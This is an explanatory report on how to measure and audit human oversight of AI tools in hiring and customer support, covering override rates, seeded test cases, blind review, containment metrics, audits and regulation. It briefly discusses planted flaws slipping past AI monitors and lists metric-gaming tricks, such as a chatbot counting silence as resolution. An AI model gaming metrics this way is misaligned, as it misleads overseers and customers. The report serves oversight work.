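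In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting human agents again while keeping the AI assistant. Customers had been able to escalate to a person all along. More human agents would presumably have helped those with difficult problems, but Klarna gave too little detail to show how many such customers there were.

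In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it credited with reducing calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that managers were answering phones. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts. Callers could still reach people, but the union's account suggests that there were too few staff to handle the calls, so escalating more of them would only have lengthened the wait.

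The bank might have foreseen the problem by doing some arithmetic. At eight minutes each, 2,000 calls take 267 hours, or about seven people working a 38-hour week. To account for 45 jobs, the average call would have had to last 51 minutes. The 45 employees may have had other duties, and the bank may have expected the bot to improve, but the announced reduction in calls was far too small to justify the cuts by itself.

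## Measuring whether human oversight works

To find out whether people are catching an AI system's mistakes, a deployer needs a record of what they did and an independent way to tell which outputs were wrong. The record is fairly easy to keep, but identifying the wrong outputs independently is much harder, and the most popular measures don't require it.

### What to log

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a company doesn't prove it has human oversight by declaring that it does. Someone has to check how often reviewers correct the AI, why, and how long they take. That requires a log entry for every decision or conversation, made when it happens.

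| What to log | Hiring example | Support example |
|---|---|---|
| AI output and version | Red, 41 out of 100; tool version and scoring rubric | "No refund due", confidence 0.84; model and policy version |
| What the human saw | Full application; score hidden until the first judgement | Payment records, chat summary, AI draft |
| Times | File opened, decision made | Customer first asked, person joined, problem fixed |
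| Action | Advanced to interview | Refunded $89 |
| Reason | "Ran a kitchen of 12 for three years" | "Charged twice" |
| Final outcome | Passed interview, turned down the job | No further contact within seven days |

For automated decisions, the ICO also expects a record of whether the person affected asked for human intervention or contested the result, and whether the decision changed. Its 2026 draft guidance emphasises clear records of how and when a human was involved, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making*.

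The second row helps to explain why an error was missed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes between whether the overseer could see signs of a problem and whether they noticed them. If a recruiter approved a wrong rejection when the screen showed only a colour, the employer should change the screen. If the recruiter had the whole application open, they may need training or more time.

Employers should break review times down by score. The ICO often saw evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to review low scorers, and an overall average can hide this. An average of one minute per applicant could mean ten minutes on each of 100 green candidates and none on 900 red ones. Short times are also better evidence than long ones. A manager who rejects 300 people in ten minutes can't have read their applications, but one who spends 20 minutes on a file may have been doing something else.

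### Why the override rate proves little

The override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that the human reviewer overturns. It depends on the share of outputs that are wrong (*e*), the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overturns (*d*), and the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overturns (*f*).

Override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose that 10% of a tool's outputs are wrong, and that a reviewer overturns 50% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The override rate is 5% + 4.5% = 9.5%. A reviewer who ignored the files and overturned 9.5% of them at random would have the same rate, and so would one who caught 95% of the errors and never overturned a right output. Over 1,000 files with 100 errors, the first reviewer would catch 50 errors on average, the second about 10, and the third 95.

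| Reviewer | Errors corrected, out of 100 | Right outputs overturned, out of 900 | Override rate | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superb | 95 | 0 | 9.5% | 5 |
| Example above | 50 | 45 | 9.5% | 95 |
| Random | about 10 | about 86 | 9.5% | 176 |

With no review at all there would be 100 wrong decisions. The reviewer in the example therefore catches half the tool's errors and barely reduces the total, because right outputs are so much more common that even a 5% slip rate nearly cancels the benefit. (The total treats every mistake as equally bad, which is often untrue.)

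An override rate near zero is more informative if the employer knows that the tool makes mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, since an operator who never overrides a machine that makes errors isn't reviewing it. In 2019, the ICO similarly wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report.

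Changes in the override rate are also hard to interpret. If an update halves the tool's errors to 5%, the example reviewer's override rate falls from 9.5% to 7.25%, even though that person works just as carefully. If a manager sets a target of 10%, reviewers can reach it by overriding borderline cases.

### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case with a known right answer, placed in someone's normal workload. An employer could take an old application that several experienced recruiters agree is strong, change the personal details, give it a red score and put it among the applications that really scored red. A support team could send an agent a chat from an invented customer, along with an AI draft that misstates the refund policy. Someone has to remove these cases before they use up an interview place or trigger a payment.

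A perfect score on a small test doesn't show that a reviewer rarely misses errors. If a reviewer misses a share *m* of errors, the chance of catching *n* in a row is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Someone who misses 10% of errors has about a 4% chance of catching 30 out of 30. A perfect score on 30 seeded errors therefore shows only, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 10%. When a reviewer misses none, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of seeded errors.

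| Seeded errors | Missed | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 30 | 0 | 10% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

Thirty seeded errors are plenty to distinguish the random reviewer, who would catch about three, from the example reviewer, who would catch about 15. Checking them takes a recruiter two hours, at four minutes each. An employer would need about 200 seeded errors per person to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two good reviewers, one who catches 90% of errors and one who catches 80%. Most employers should therefore pool the results and judge the team.

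The test also needs cases in which the AI is right. Otherwise a reviewer who overturns everything gets full marks.

In customer support, it's worth testing the whole chain, from the chatbot's decision to escalate to the human agent's response. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which is about how AI developers check the work of their own AI agents, proposes measuring the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. If a chatbot escalates 60% of the chats that need a person, and the human agents resolve 90% of those correctly, only 54% of the customers who needed a person get the right result, although a test of the human agents alone would give 90%.

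Seeded cases are fairly easy to game. A manager who wants a good score can plant obvious errors, and reviewers can warn each other about fake applicants. Someone outside the team should choose the cases, ideally by copying mistakes the tool has actually made. Reviewers who know that tests are coming may also pay more attention. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats this as one of the purposes of seeding, but the effect depends on continuing the tests. A catch rate measured during a single week of announced tests probably overstates the rate for the rest of the year.

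### Blind second review

Seeded cases show how people handle errors the employer thought of. To find other errors, a second reviewer can judge a random sample of real cases without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision.

The sample should include both overrides and agreements. Suppose the first reviewer overturned 95 of 1,000 outputs and accepted 905. A second reviewer rereads 50 of the overrides and 100 of the agreements, which takes ten hours at four minutes each, and concludes that 26 of the overrides were justified and that six of the agreements let a wrong output through. The employer then scales each result up to the group it came from:

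- Justified overrides: 95 × 26/50 ≈ 49
- Missed errors: 905 × 6/100 ≈ 54
- Share of outputs that were wrong (*e*): (49 + 54)/1,000 ≈ 10%
- Share of wrong outputs overturned (*d*): 49/103 ≈ 48%
- Share of right outputs overturned (*f*): 46/897 ≈ 5%

The override rate does not show any of these quantities, and these estimates of them are rough. Six errors in a sample of 100 is consistent with a true error rate of about 2% to 13%, so the reviewer's real catch rate could be as low as 30% or as high as 71%.

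The second reviewer makes mistakes too. If that person wrongly disagrees with 5% of good decisions, about five of the six "missed errors" could be false alarms. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a study of AI systems that make clinical decisions, includes useful precautions. All ten of its clinicians first rated the same 50 errors to measure how far they agreed. A senior reviewer then checked a random 10% of the remaining items that did not already require senior review. An employer could similarly have two recruiters judge the same 50 files before either starts on the sample. If they disagree on 15, the hiring manager needs to clarify the requirements before anyone can sensibly count errors.

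### Sensitivity and bias

Once an employer has estimates of *d* and *f*, it can use signal detection theory to separate two reasons why reviewers differ. *Sensitivity* is how well reviewers can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and *bias*, or criterion, is how much evidence they want before they overturn an output. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

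Let *H* be the hit rate, the share of wrong outputs overturned, and *F* the false-alarm rate, the share of right outputs overturned. (These are the *d* and *f* of the earlier formula.) The usual measures are

sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bias = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64. A sensitivity of zero means that the reviewer can't tell right from wrong at all. A positive bias means reluctance to overturn.

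| Reviewer | *H* | *F* | Sensitivity | Bias | Wrong decisions in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 5% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 95 |
| Willing | 80% | 21% | 1.6 | 0.0 | 209 |
| Random | 9.5% | 9.5% | 0 | 1.3 | 176 |

The cautious and willing reviewers are equally good at telling the tool's errors from its correct decisions. The willing reviewer catches 30 more errors but wrongly overturns 144 more decisions, and so is the better choice only if a missed error is at least about five times as harmful as a needless override. This seems quite likely when the tool has rejected someone, because a needless override then leads only to an extra interview.

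*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the best criterion. The reviewer should overturn an output when the evidence is at least *β* times as likely to appear with a wrong output as with a right one, where

*β* = (1 − *e*)/*e* × (cost of a needless override)/(cost of a missed error).

Each cost is the full difference between getting that case right and getting it wrong. With 10% of outputs wrong and equal costs, *β* is 9, so a reviewer should overturn an output only on strong evidence. If missing an error costs nine times as much as overturning a correct output, *β* is 1, and the reviewer should overturn whenever the evidence points even slightly towards a mistake. An employer can explain a *β* of 1 to recruiters in practical terms by telling them to advance a low scorer when in doubt.

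The paper also addresses scores of 0% and 100%, which are common on short tests but don't work in the formulas. The standard fix adds half a case to the hits and one to the total, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.

Measuring accuracy alone can miss a change in bias. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people in the UK judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others had different kinds of help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation needed about as much evidence as those with no AI, but they took 48.5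 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for the quickest group.

Benk and Miller describe the shift as a hidden bias that experts share. The participants were members of the public, so the "experts" were just people who knew more about this kind of puzzle. Everyone started out reluctant to say that a theme was present, and the recommendations reduced that reluctance, which isn't obviously harmful. Still, the result is a good reason to report the two kinds of error separately. A hiring team whose accuracy stays at 90% after a redesign may have started rejecting more good applicants and interviewing fewer weak ones.

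### Later outcomes and rejected applicants

Some errors also surface later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording how serious each defect was and whether someone found it during review, after review but before use, or after use had begun. A support team can easily record how serious an error was and whether the agent corrected the draft, a quality checker found the error the next day, or the customer came back angry. If the number of errors found by customers grows, either the review is getting worse or customers have become more persistent.

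In hiring, outcomes are available only for candidates who advance, and employers don't always collect those. The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* describes an employer that didn't track how often its reviewers offered jobs to people with red scores. Suppose this employer found that reviewers had overridden the tool to interview 20 people with red scores and nine passed, compared with 50 of 100 people with green scores. The similar pass rates would suggest that the overrides were well chosen, but the employer would still know almost nothing about the people with red scores who weren't interviewed.

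For those applicants there is no *ground truth*, or independently known right answer. Dell'Acqua's experiment had one because the applicants had already taken a maths test. An employer has a few imperfect substitutes.

The best way to find the tool's mistaken rejections is probably to interview a random sample of rejected applicants without telling the interviewers how the tool scored them. If 5% of the rejections are mistakes, 60 interviews will find about three. At 45 minutes each, the interviews take 45 hours, so this makes most sense for an employer that fills the same role repeatedly and can spread that time over many hires. Interviews are also fallible, so passing one doesn't prove that the applicant would have done the job well.

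An easier test is to run the original applications of successful employees through the tool. If it gives red scores to a fifth of the company's best engineers, something is wrong with the tool. But earlier recruiters chose all those engineers, so the test can't detect a bias the tool shares with those recruiters.

Appeals are the weakest substitute. *Just AI Governance* warns against judging an objection process by the number of cases, because people may not know about it or may fear the consequences of complaining. The share of appeals that succeed doesn't give the tool's error rate either. If people appeal 18 of 900 rejections and win six, that doesn't mean a third of the 900 were wrong, because people with a strong case are presumably more likely to appeal.

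### Impact ratios before and after review

A reviewer can have good sensitivity overall and still make most of their mistakes about one group of applicants. The impact ratio, which compares the groups' selection rates, helps detect this. Calculating it before and after human review shows how the reviewer changed it.

Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply. The tool shortlists 72 men and 28 women. A recruiter then drops six of the men and advances eight women the tool had rejected.

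| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 72 of 600 (12%) | 28 of 400 (7%) | 0.58 |
| After the recruiter | 66 of 600 (11%) | 36 of 400 (9%) | 0.82 |

Both rows have to use everyone who applied. If the employer started counting at the shortlist, the tool's effect would disappear from the figures.

The tool alone fails the four-fifths rule, the American rule of thumb that sets the minimum ratio at 0.8, but the combined process passes. The rule is only a screening test for discrimination, and it works badly with very small and very large numbers. If the employer hires six of the men and four of the women, the ratio is exactly 1. Hiring one more man and one fewer woman would lower it to 0.64, although a single hire can easily be due to chance. An employer that selects 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.9, even though the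 gap amounts to 500 women and is almost certainly not due to chance. Employers should therefore also test for statistical significance.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether the right people got through. The recruiter could have produced the second row by picking eight women at random. A company can also improve its shortlist ratio by adding women and then rejecting them all at interview, so it should calculate the ratio at every stage up to the job offer. Equal selection rates are only one definition of fairness. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, note that no system can satisfy every definition at once, so an overseer may have no agreed standard for what counts as an unfair output.

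Missing data can also distort the figures. Most of the tools in the ICO's evidence ask for demographic information in an optional question at the end, and people who skip it are left out of the calculation. Some employers in that evidence ran bias reviews every month, which is good practice, but a firm with 40 applicants a month should combine several months of data before drawing conclusions.

The four-fifths rule, which comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that four US agencies adopted in 1978, may soon lose its official status. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines' approach to discriminatory effects conflicts with federal employment law, and in July the government removed references to them from its own hiring regulations, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. The Equal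 Employment Opportunity Commission also plans to rescind its version of the guidelines. The National Law Review reports a projected effective date of January 2027, though the commission had not issued a final rule at the time. Employers will still have reason to calculate the ratio, because New York City's bias audits require it and it remains a quick way to notice a problem.

### Containment and resolution in customer support

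Companies like the containment rate because software can calculate it automatically. Botpress' *Containment rate* gives the usual formula as 1 minus the share of conversations the chatbot escalated. Under this formula, customers who give up count as successes.

Vendors define containment differently. In a case study, the chatbot company Wysdom defined it as resolving a problem without a live agent, and set a target of 36%. LiveChatAI's *Chatbot Containment Rate in 2026* counts anyone who closes the chat without asking for a human, and puts top performers at 80% to 90%. Comparing those two figures wouldn't show which chatbot was better. Resolve247's *Support Metrics* sensibly recommends counting abandoned chats separately. There may be many of them. Ada, a chatbot company that has turned against the measure, cites another vendor's estimate that up to 20% of "contained" tickets came from customers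 who left because the chatbot wasn't helping.

The resolution rate is the share of problems that either a chatbot or a person solved. The two rates can move in opposite directions. Suppose a company handles 10,000 problems a month, and at the start of October it moves the "talk to a person" button behind another menu without changing the chatbot.

| Measure | How to calculate it | September | October |
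|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Chats that never reached a person ÷ all chats | 60% | 70% |
| Resolution | Problems solved ÷ all problems | 79% | 72.5% |
| Missed escalations | Chats that needed a person but never reached one ÷ all that needed one | 32% | 49% |
| Needless escalations | Chats the chatbot could have solved ÷ all that reached a person | 20% | 20% |
| Abandonment | Customers who asked for a person and left first ÷ all who asked | 10% | 38% |
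| Time from request to person | Median, for customers who got through | 6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Repeat contact | Customers back with the same problem within seven days ÷ all customers | 12.6% | 16.5% |

In both months, 3,600 customers asked for a person and the system escalated another 760 chats by itself. The number of customers who asked but gave up rose from 360 in September to 1,360 in October, so the number of chats that reached an agent fell from 4,000 to 3,000. Of the 1,000 extra customers who gave up, 200 had problems that the chatbot then solved, and the other 800 needed a person. Agents solve 85% of the cases they get, so they solved 850 fewer in October, and the total number of solved problems fell from 7,900 to 7,250.

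Containment and waiting time both improved in October, but 650 more problems went unsolved, which a manager who looked only at those two measures would miss. The wait became shorter because so many people left the queue. At $6 a case, the company saved $6,000 on agents, but the change lost money overall if an unsolved problem costs the company more than about $9.

Repeat contact is a warning sign here, but it understates the damage because the example assumes that only 60% of customers with an unsolved problem come back. If the company counted everyone else as satisfied, it would put October's resolution rate at 83.5%, which is 11 points too high. For a more accurate figure, it has to check a random sample of contained chats against the account records or ask the customers. The share of contained chats left unsolved rose from 25% to 33%, and a company would need to check about 500 chats a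 month to detect a change of that size reliably.

Deciding which escalations were "needless" also takes judgement. A customer who wants a person to answer a simple question has a reason to be transferred, and in California will soon have a right to be. Companies should therefore report the transfers customers requested separately from those the system started. Otherwise, a team with a target for cutting needless escalations will be tempted to refuse requests.

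Every measure in the table is open to similar tricks:

- A chatbot can ask "Did that help?" and count silence as a yes, which raises the resolution rate.
- An agent can say hello within a minute and put the customer on hold, which shortens the time to a person.
- The company can start timing at the customer's second request.
- Staff can file a returning customer's complaint under a new subject, which lowers repeat contact.

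Some of these tricks are harder to hide if the company splits the time into stages, as *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* does for AI developers. Its stages run from an AI agent's action to a warning, from the warning to a human review, and from the review to a fix. For a customer charged twice, the last stage ends when the refund arrives, so greeting the customer quickly doesn't shorten it.

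## Auditing human oversight

An audit of human oversight compares what an organisation claims about its human safeguard with what happens in practice. The measures in the previous section provide much of the evidence, but an auditor must also decide which claim to test and whom to believe.

### An audit in seven steps

#### 1. Fix the claim

The claim "A recruiter can override every shortlist" could mean that the software has a working override button, or that recruiters catch the tool's mistakes. An auditor can easily confirm the first, but most readers will assume the second. The auditor and the employer should agree on wording that evidence could refute, such as "From July to September, a recruiter considered every application before the rejection went out, and could advance the applicant without anyone's permission."

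For the claim that "a customer can always reach a person", the company likewise has to specify the channels, the hours, the longest acceptable wait and what the person must be able to do.

One verified counterexample disproves a claim about "every" applicant or what customers can "always" do, but no sample can prove such a claim. If 60 test contacts all reach a person, the failure rate is probably below 5%. With 3,600 customers a month asking for a person, that rate could still mean up to 180 failures a month.

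#### 2. Read the policies and contracts

The auditor needs the review policy, the staff rota, the performance targets, the refund limits and the contract with the provider. Sometimes these documents alone are enough to refute the claim of human oversight. If 1,000 applications need 67 hours of reading and the rota gives one recruiter 15 hours, the recruiter has 54 seconds per file. A contract that stops the employer from exporting its own logs is also a finding.

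Staff targets deserve particular attention in an audit. *Human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a TechDispatch paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' data protection authority, describes Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automated the recovery of welfare overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

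#### 3. Watch the work

The auditor should sit with several reviewers, including at the busiest time of the week, and ask one of them to reverse a real decision that needs reversing. The auditor should then follow the case until the applicant has an interview invitation or the customer has received the money.

People work more carefully when someone is watching. If a recruiter spends four minutes on each file in front of the auditor, but the logs show a typical time of 20 seconds, the auditor should report that the recruiter can do the job properly and usually doesn't.

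#### 4. Draw a sample of logs

The auditor should draw the sample from a complete export, because a manager who picks the cases can leave out the bad ones. Before sampling, the auditor should check that the export is complete. If the email system sent 900 rejections and the review log contains 840, the auditor should find out why 60 are missing.

For each sampled rejection, the auditor compares when it was sent with when a recruiter first opened the file. A rejection sent before anyone opened the file is strong evidence against the claim of human review, though the auditor should ask whether the recruiter read a copy elsewhere. An opened file doesn't prove that anyone read it. A second reviewer can then judge some of the files blind.

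Audits of customer support should sample from all conversations, because a list of escalations leaves out the customers who asked for a person and never got one.

#### 5. Run seeded cases or mystery-customer contacts

Airport security offers a precedent for seeded cases. TechDispatch describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught each one. Immediate feedback is good for training, but an auditor should probably withhold it until the test ends, because reviewers may otherwise learn to recognise the fake cases.

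Mystery customers should vary the channel, the time of day and the wording of their request. Some should bring a problem that only a refund will solve, to find out whether the person who answers can give one. A few should ask a question whose answer the auditor already knows and accept the chatbot's reply. The auditor should include any wrong replies in the findings, even though they don't refute the claim that "a customer can always reach a person".

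Auditors for New York State's Comptroller made test calls to check how New York City handles complaints about hiring tools. The city's hotline misrouted 75% of the calls, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The system didn't record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools, so an auditor who read only the complaint log would have missed the problem.

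#### 6. Interview reviewers without managers present

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change the category. According to TechDispatch, some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. An auditor who looked only at the software and the official rules would have concluded that the advisers could override the algorithm.

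Specific questions work better than asking whether people feel free to disagree. For example, an auditor can ask recruiters when they last overturned a score and what happened next, or what their manager would do if they advanced ten low-scoring candidates this week. In a team of three, even an anonymous quotation can identify the speaker, so the auditor may need to paraphrase.

#### 7. Write the findings

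The auditor reports whether each part of the claim was supported, refuted or left untested. An auditor who couldn't get the logs should write "untested", because "no problems found" would suggest that the auditor had checked the logs.

A useful finding might read: "The claim is refuted. Of 100 randomly sampled rejections, 38 went out before anyone opened the file, which suggests that about 340 of all 900 did. The rota allowed 54 seconds per application. HR should reopen the affected applications and either add staff or tell applicants that software rejects them. We will retest in March." The finding mentions the rota because blaming the recruiter would not fix the cause.

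### What counts as evidence

| Claim | Would support it | Would refute it | Proves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter can override every shortlist | Reviewers advance seeded low scorers alone, and the system issues the invitations | The system rejects someone a recruiter advanced, or a manager forbids overrides | A screenshot of the override button |
| A recruiter considers every applicant before rejection | Complete logs show files opened in time, and reviewers catch most seeded errors | A rejection went out before anyone considered the file | A training certificate, a written policy or a high rate of agreement with the tool |
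| A customer can always reach a person | Varied test contacts all get through within the promised time | One verified request fails during opening hours | A high containment rate, or the average wait of those who got through |
| That person can solve the problem | Test refunds and corrections arrive | The agent has no authority and no route to someone who has | The number of completed transfers |

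A training certificate proves only that a reviewer attended a course. It might help explain why the reviewer did well on seeded cases, but it can't replace testing the reviewer on them.

### The Supervisor's twelve assumptions

TechDispatch lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that often turn out to be wrong. They make a good checklist, though the paper doesn't interpret the law or state official EDPS policy. This table pairs each assumption with a test for hiring or customer support.

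| Assumption | A way to test it |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers planned for | Enter foreign qualifications, career breaks and complaints that cover two subjects |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | Send it cases that no rule covers and count the handovers |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | Have reviewers judge similar files with and without the score |
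| A decision isn't automated if a human supervises | Look for rejections that nobody considered |
| The human has the authority to decide | Trace the last few overrides and what happened to the people who made them |
| Humans and machines work better together | Compare the errors of the tool alone, the reviewer alone and both together |
| The human has a practical way to override | Time an override in the live system and check that the outcome changes |
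| Explanations improve oversight | Seed wrong outputs with plausible explanations |
| Oversight can make up for a poor system | Measure the tool's error rate before review |
| The human knows what to do | Give several reviewers the same case separately |
| The human is able to do it | Repeat the test at the end of a long shift |
| The human has suitable intentions | Compare bonuses and targets with the purpose of the review |

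These assumptions sometimes hold. The recruiters at the Danish job portal Jobindex, for example, improved the gender balance of the AI's list. TechDispatch illustrates each assumption with a failure, often from aviation, policing or medicine, so its examples can't show how common such failures are in hiring.

An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. Like an override rate, that figure means little until someone independently judges a sample of the cases.

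### What the standards ask for

Companies don't yet have a finished European standard on human oversight. The draft prEN 18229-1 originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight, according to the Serbian standards body ISS, but it now covers only logging. It went out for comment in May 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). CEN lists a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin.

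The logging draft, which is mainly for providers, requires a system to record events automatically, partly so that deployers can monitor how it operates. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how *the system* was functioning. Its only section specifically on recording the people involved in a review concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. A hiring tool's logs could therefore be good by this standard and still show little about what the recruiter did, so an employer should ask separately for records of the recruiter's actions.

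Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, lists clauses on reviewing decisions afterwards, overloaded overseers and testing for automation bias. It treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions. This distinction is useful because a recruiter who can ignore a score before deciding may still be unable to undo a rejection the next day. According to DIN, the German consultation closed on 7 October 2026, so the requirements could still change.

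The clause on testing for automation bias could be the most valuable of these if it requires a real experiment. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written when the AI Act was still a proposal, called for the Act to require randomised trials of whether oversight works for each high-risk use. It also argued that nobody should deploy a system with biases that human oversight can't prevent. The final Act doesn't require such trials.

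ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 and already in use, requires an organisation to set a policy for managing AI, assess risks, choose controls and audit itself at planned intervals. An outside body can certify that the organisation does this. The certificate is evidence of an orderly process, but a company could hold one even if its recruiters miss most of the tool's errors. It also doesn't establish compliance with the AI Act, for which Europe is drafting a separate quality management standard. More specific international guidance, ISO/IEC 42105, reached the draft stage in November 2025, according to DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025).

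### The UK regulator's audits of providers

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited companies that develop or provide AI recruitment tools. The ICO made 296 recommendations and found a lack of accuracy testing, among other problems, according to the law firm Hunton. The ICO (2024) reported that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and that others guessed people's gender and ethnicity from their names.

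A recruiter could have read every file on the screen without discovering that the tool had inferred a candidate's ethnicity or that a filter had removed other candidates. Audits of providers can therefore find errors that even excellent human review would miss.

The companies accepted every recommendation at least in part. The ICO announced that it had confirmed they carried out the recommended actions, but the same announcement quotes one company as "actively working to implement" them. The quotation may have been out of date by then, but an auditor should still retest a fix before calling it finished.

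The audits were limited to companies that consented, and they excluded generative AI, according to Inside Privacy. Many recruiters now use generative AI to write criteria and summarise candidates, so a current audit would need to include it. The audits did cover human review, according to the law firm Shoosmiths, but a provider can't demonstrate what its customers' recruiters do when they are busy. The ICO's later evidence from employers was less reassuring.

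### New York City's bias audits leave the recruiter untested

Local Law 144 requires a yearly audit by an independent auditor. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, or how highly it scores them, and then works out the impact ratios. The employer must publish these ratios in a summary.

The impact ratio published for a hiring tool does not take the recruiter's decisions into account. Suppose a tool shortlists 60 of 600 men and 38 of 400 women, an impact ratio of 0.95. A recruiter then drops three of the men and 14 of the women, which lowers the ratio to 0.63. The published figure for the tool is still 0.95, as it would be if the recruiter had approved the list without reading it or had carefully corrected its mistakes.

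The law even gives employers a reason to claim that their recruiters play a large part in decisions. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, employers can properly consider themselves exempt if they ensure that human managers play the predominant role. An employer can therefore avoid an audit of its tool by making an untested claim about its recruiters. Anyone relying on this exemption should check the logs to see how often managers reject candidates with low scores. If they reject almost all of them, it will be hard to argue that the score didn't predominate.

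The exemption also makes it hard for outsiders to interpret a missing audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 bias audits and 13 of the required notices. Some of the other 373 employers may have been breaking the law, but others may have had no covered tool or may have decided that their managers had the final word.

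Official enforcement has been weak too. DCWP, the city agency that enforces the law, reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, involving issues such as the auditor's independence and the data. The difference is too large to dismiss, even though these violations have not been established. According to DLA Piper, DCWP hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

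DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That isn't very reassuring, because the agency relied mainly on complaints and most test complaints never reached it. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and promised to use interviews and tool demonstrations more. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells bias audits, DCWP declined to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. Interviews could at least show whether managers really make the decisions, though the law would still not require managers to catch the tool's errors.

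### What Mobley v Workday may reveal

A lawsuit can force companies to produce records they would not show a voluntary auditor. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminate. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. In May 2025 a federal court allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants could join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this step as a low bar. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026).

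Workday's defence depends partly on human oversight. In 2025 it argued that its system can't automatically reject anyone without the employer's participation, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The court found that, at that early stage, it was enough for Mobley to allege that Workday took part in a practice with discriminatory effects.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse broader class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

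Employers' records could test that claim. Workday's position will look much weaker if they show that recruiters rejected nearly every low-rated applicant within seconds, and stronger if recruiters often advanced such applicants. The results may well differ between employers, which would support Workday's argument that the court can't judge them all together.

One of Workday's comparisons is less persuasive. Workday says applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. But people generally join a case like this because employers turned them down, so their results would look alike even if the feature had changed who got rejected. A fair comparison would need the outcomes of all applicants.

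Workday also argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. Even if that's true, the AI may have scored them, and applicants usually can't find out, which is a good reason for employers to log every score. The case may end without much public evidence, because the parties could settle or the court could keep records sealed. So far the court has made no finding that the tools discriminated.

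### Internal or independent auditors

Internal auditors can usually get the logs, watch the work and return next month at little cost. For one hiring team, the seven steps might take 56 hours:

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Reading policies and contracts | 8 |
| Watching reviewers | 8 |
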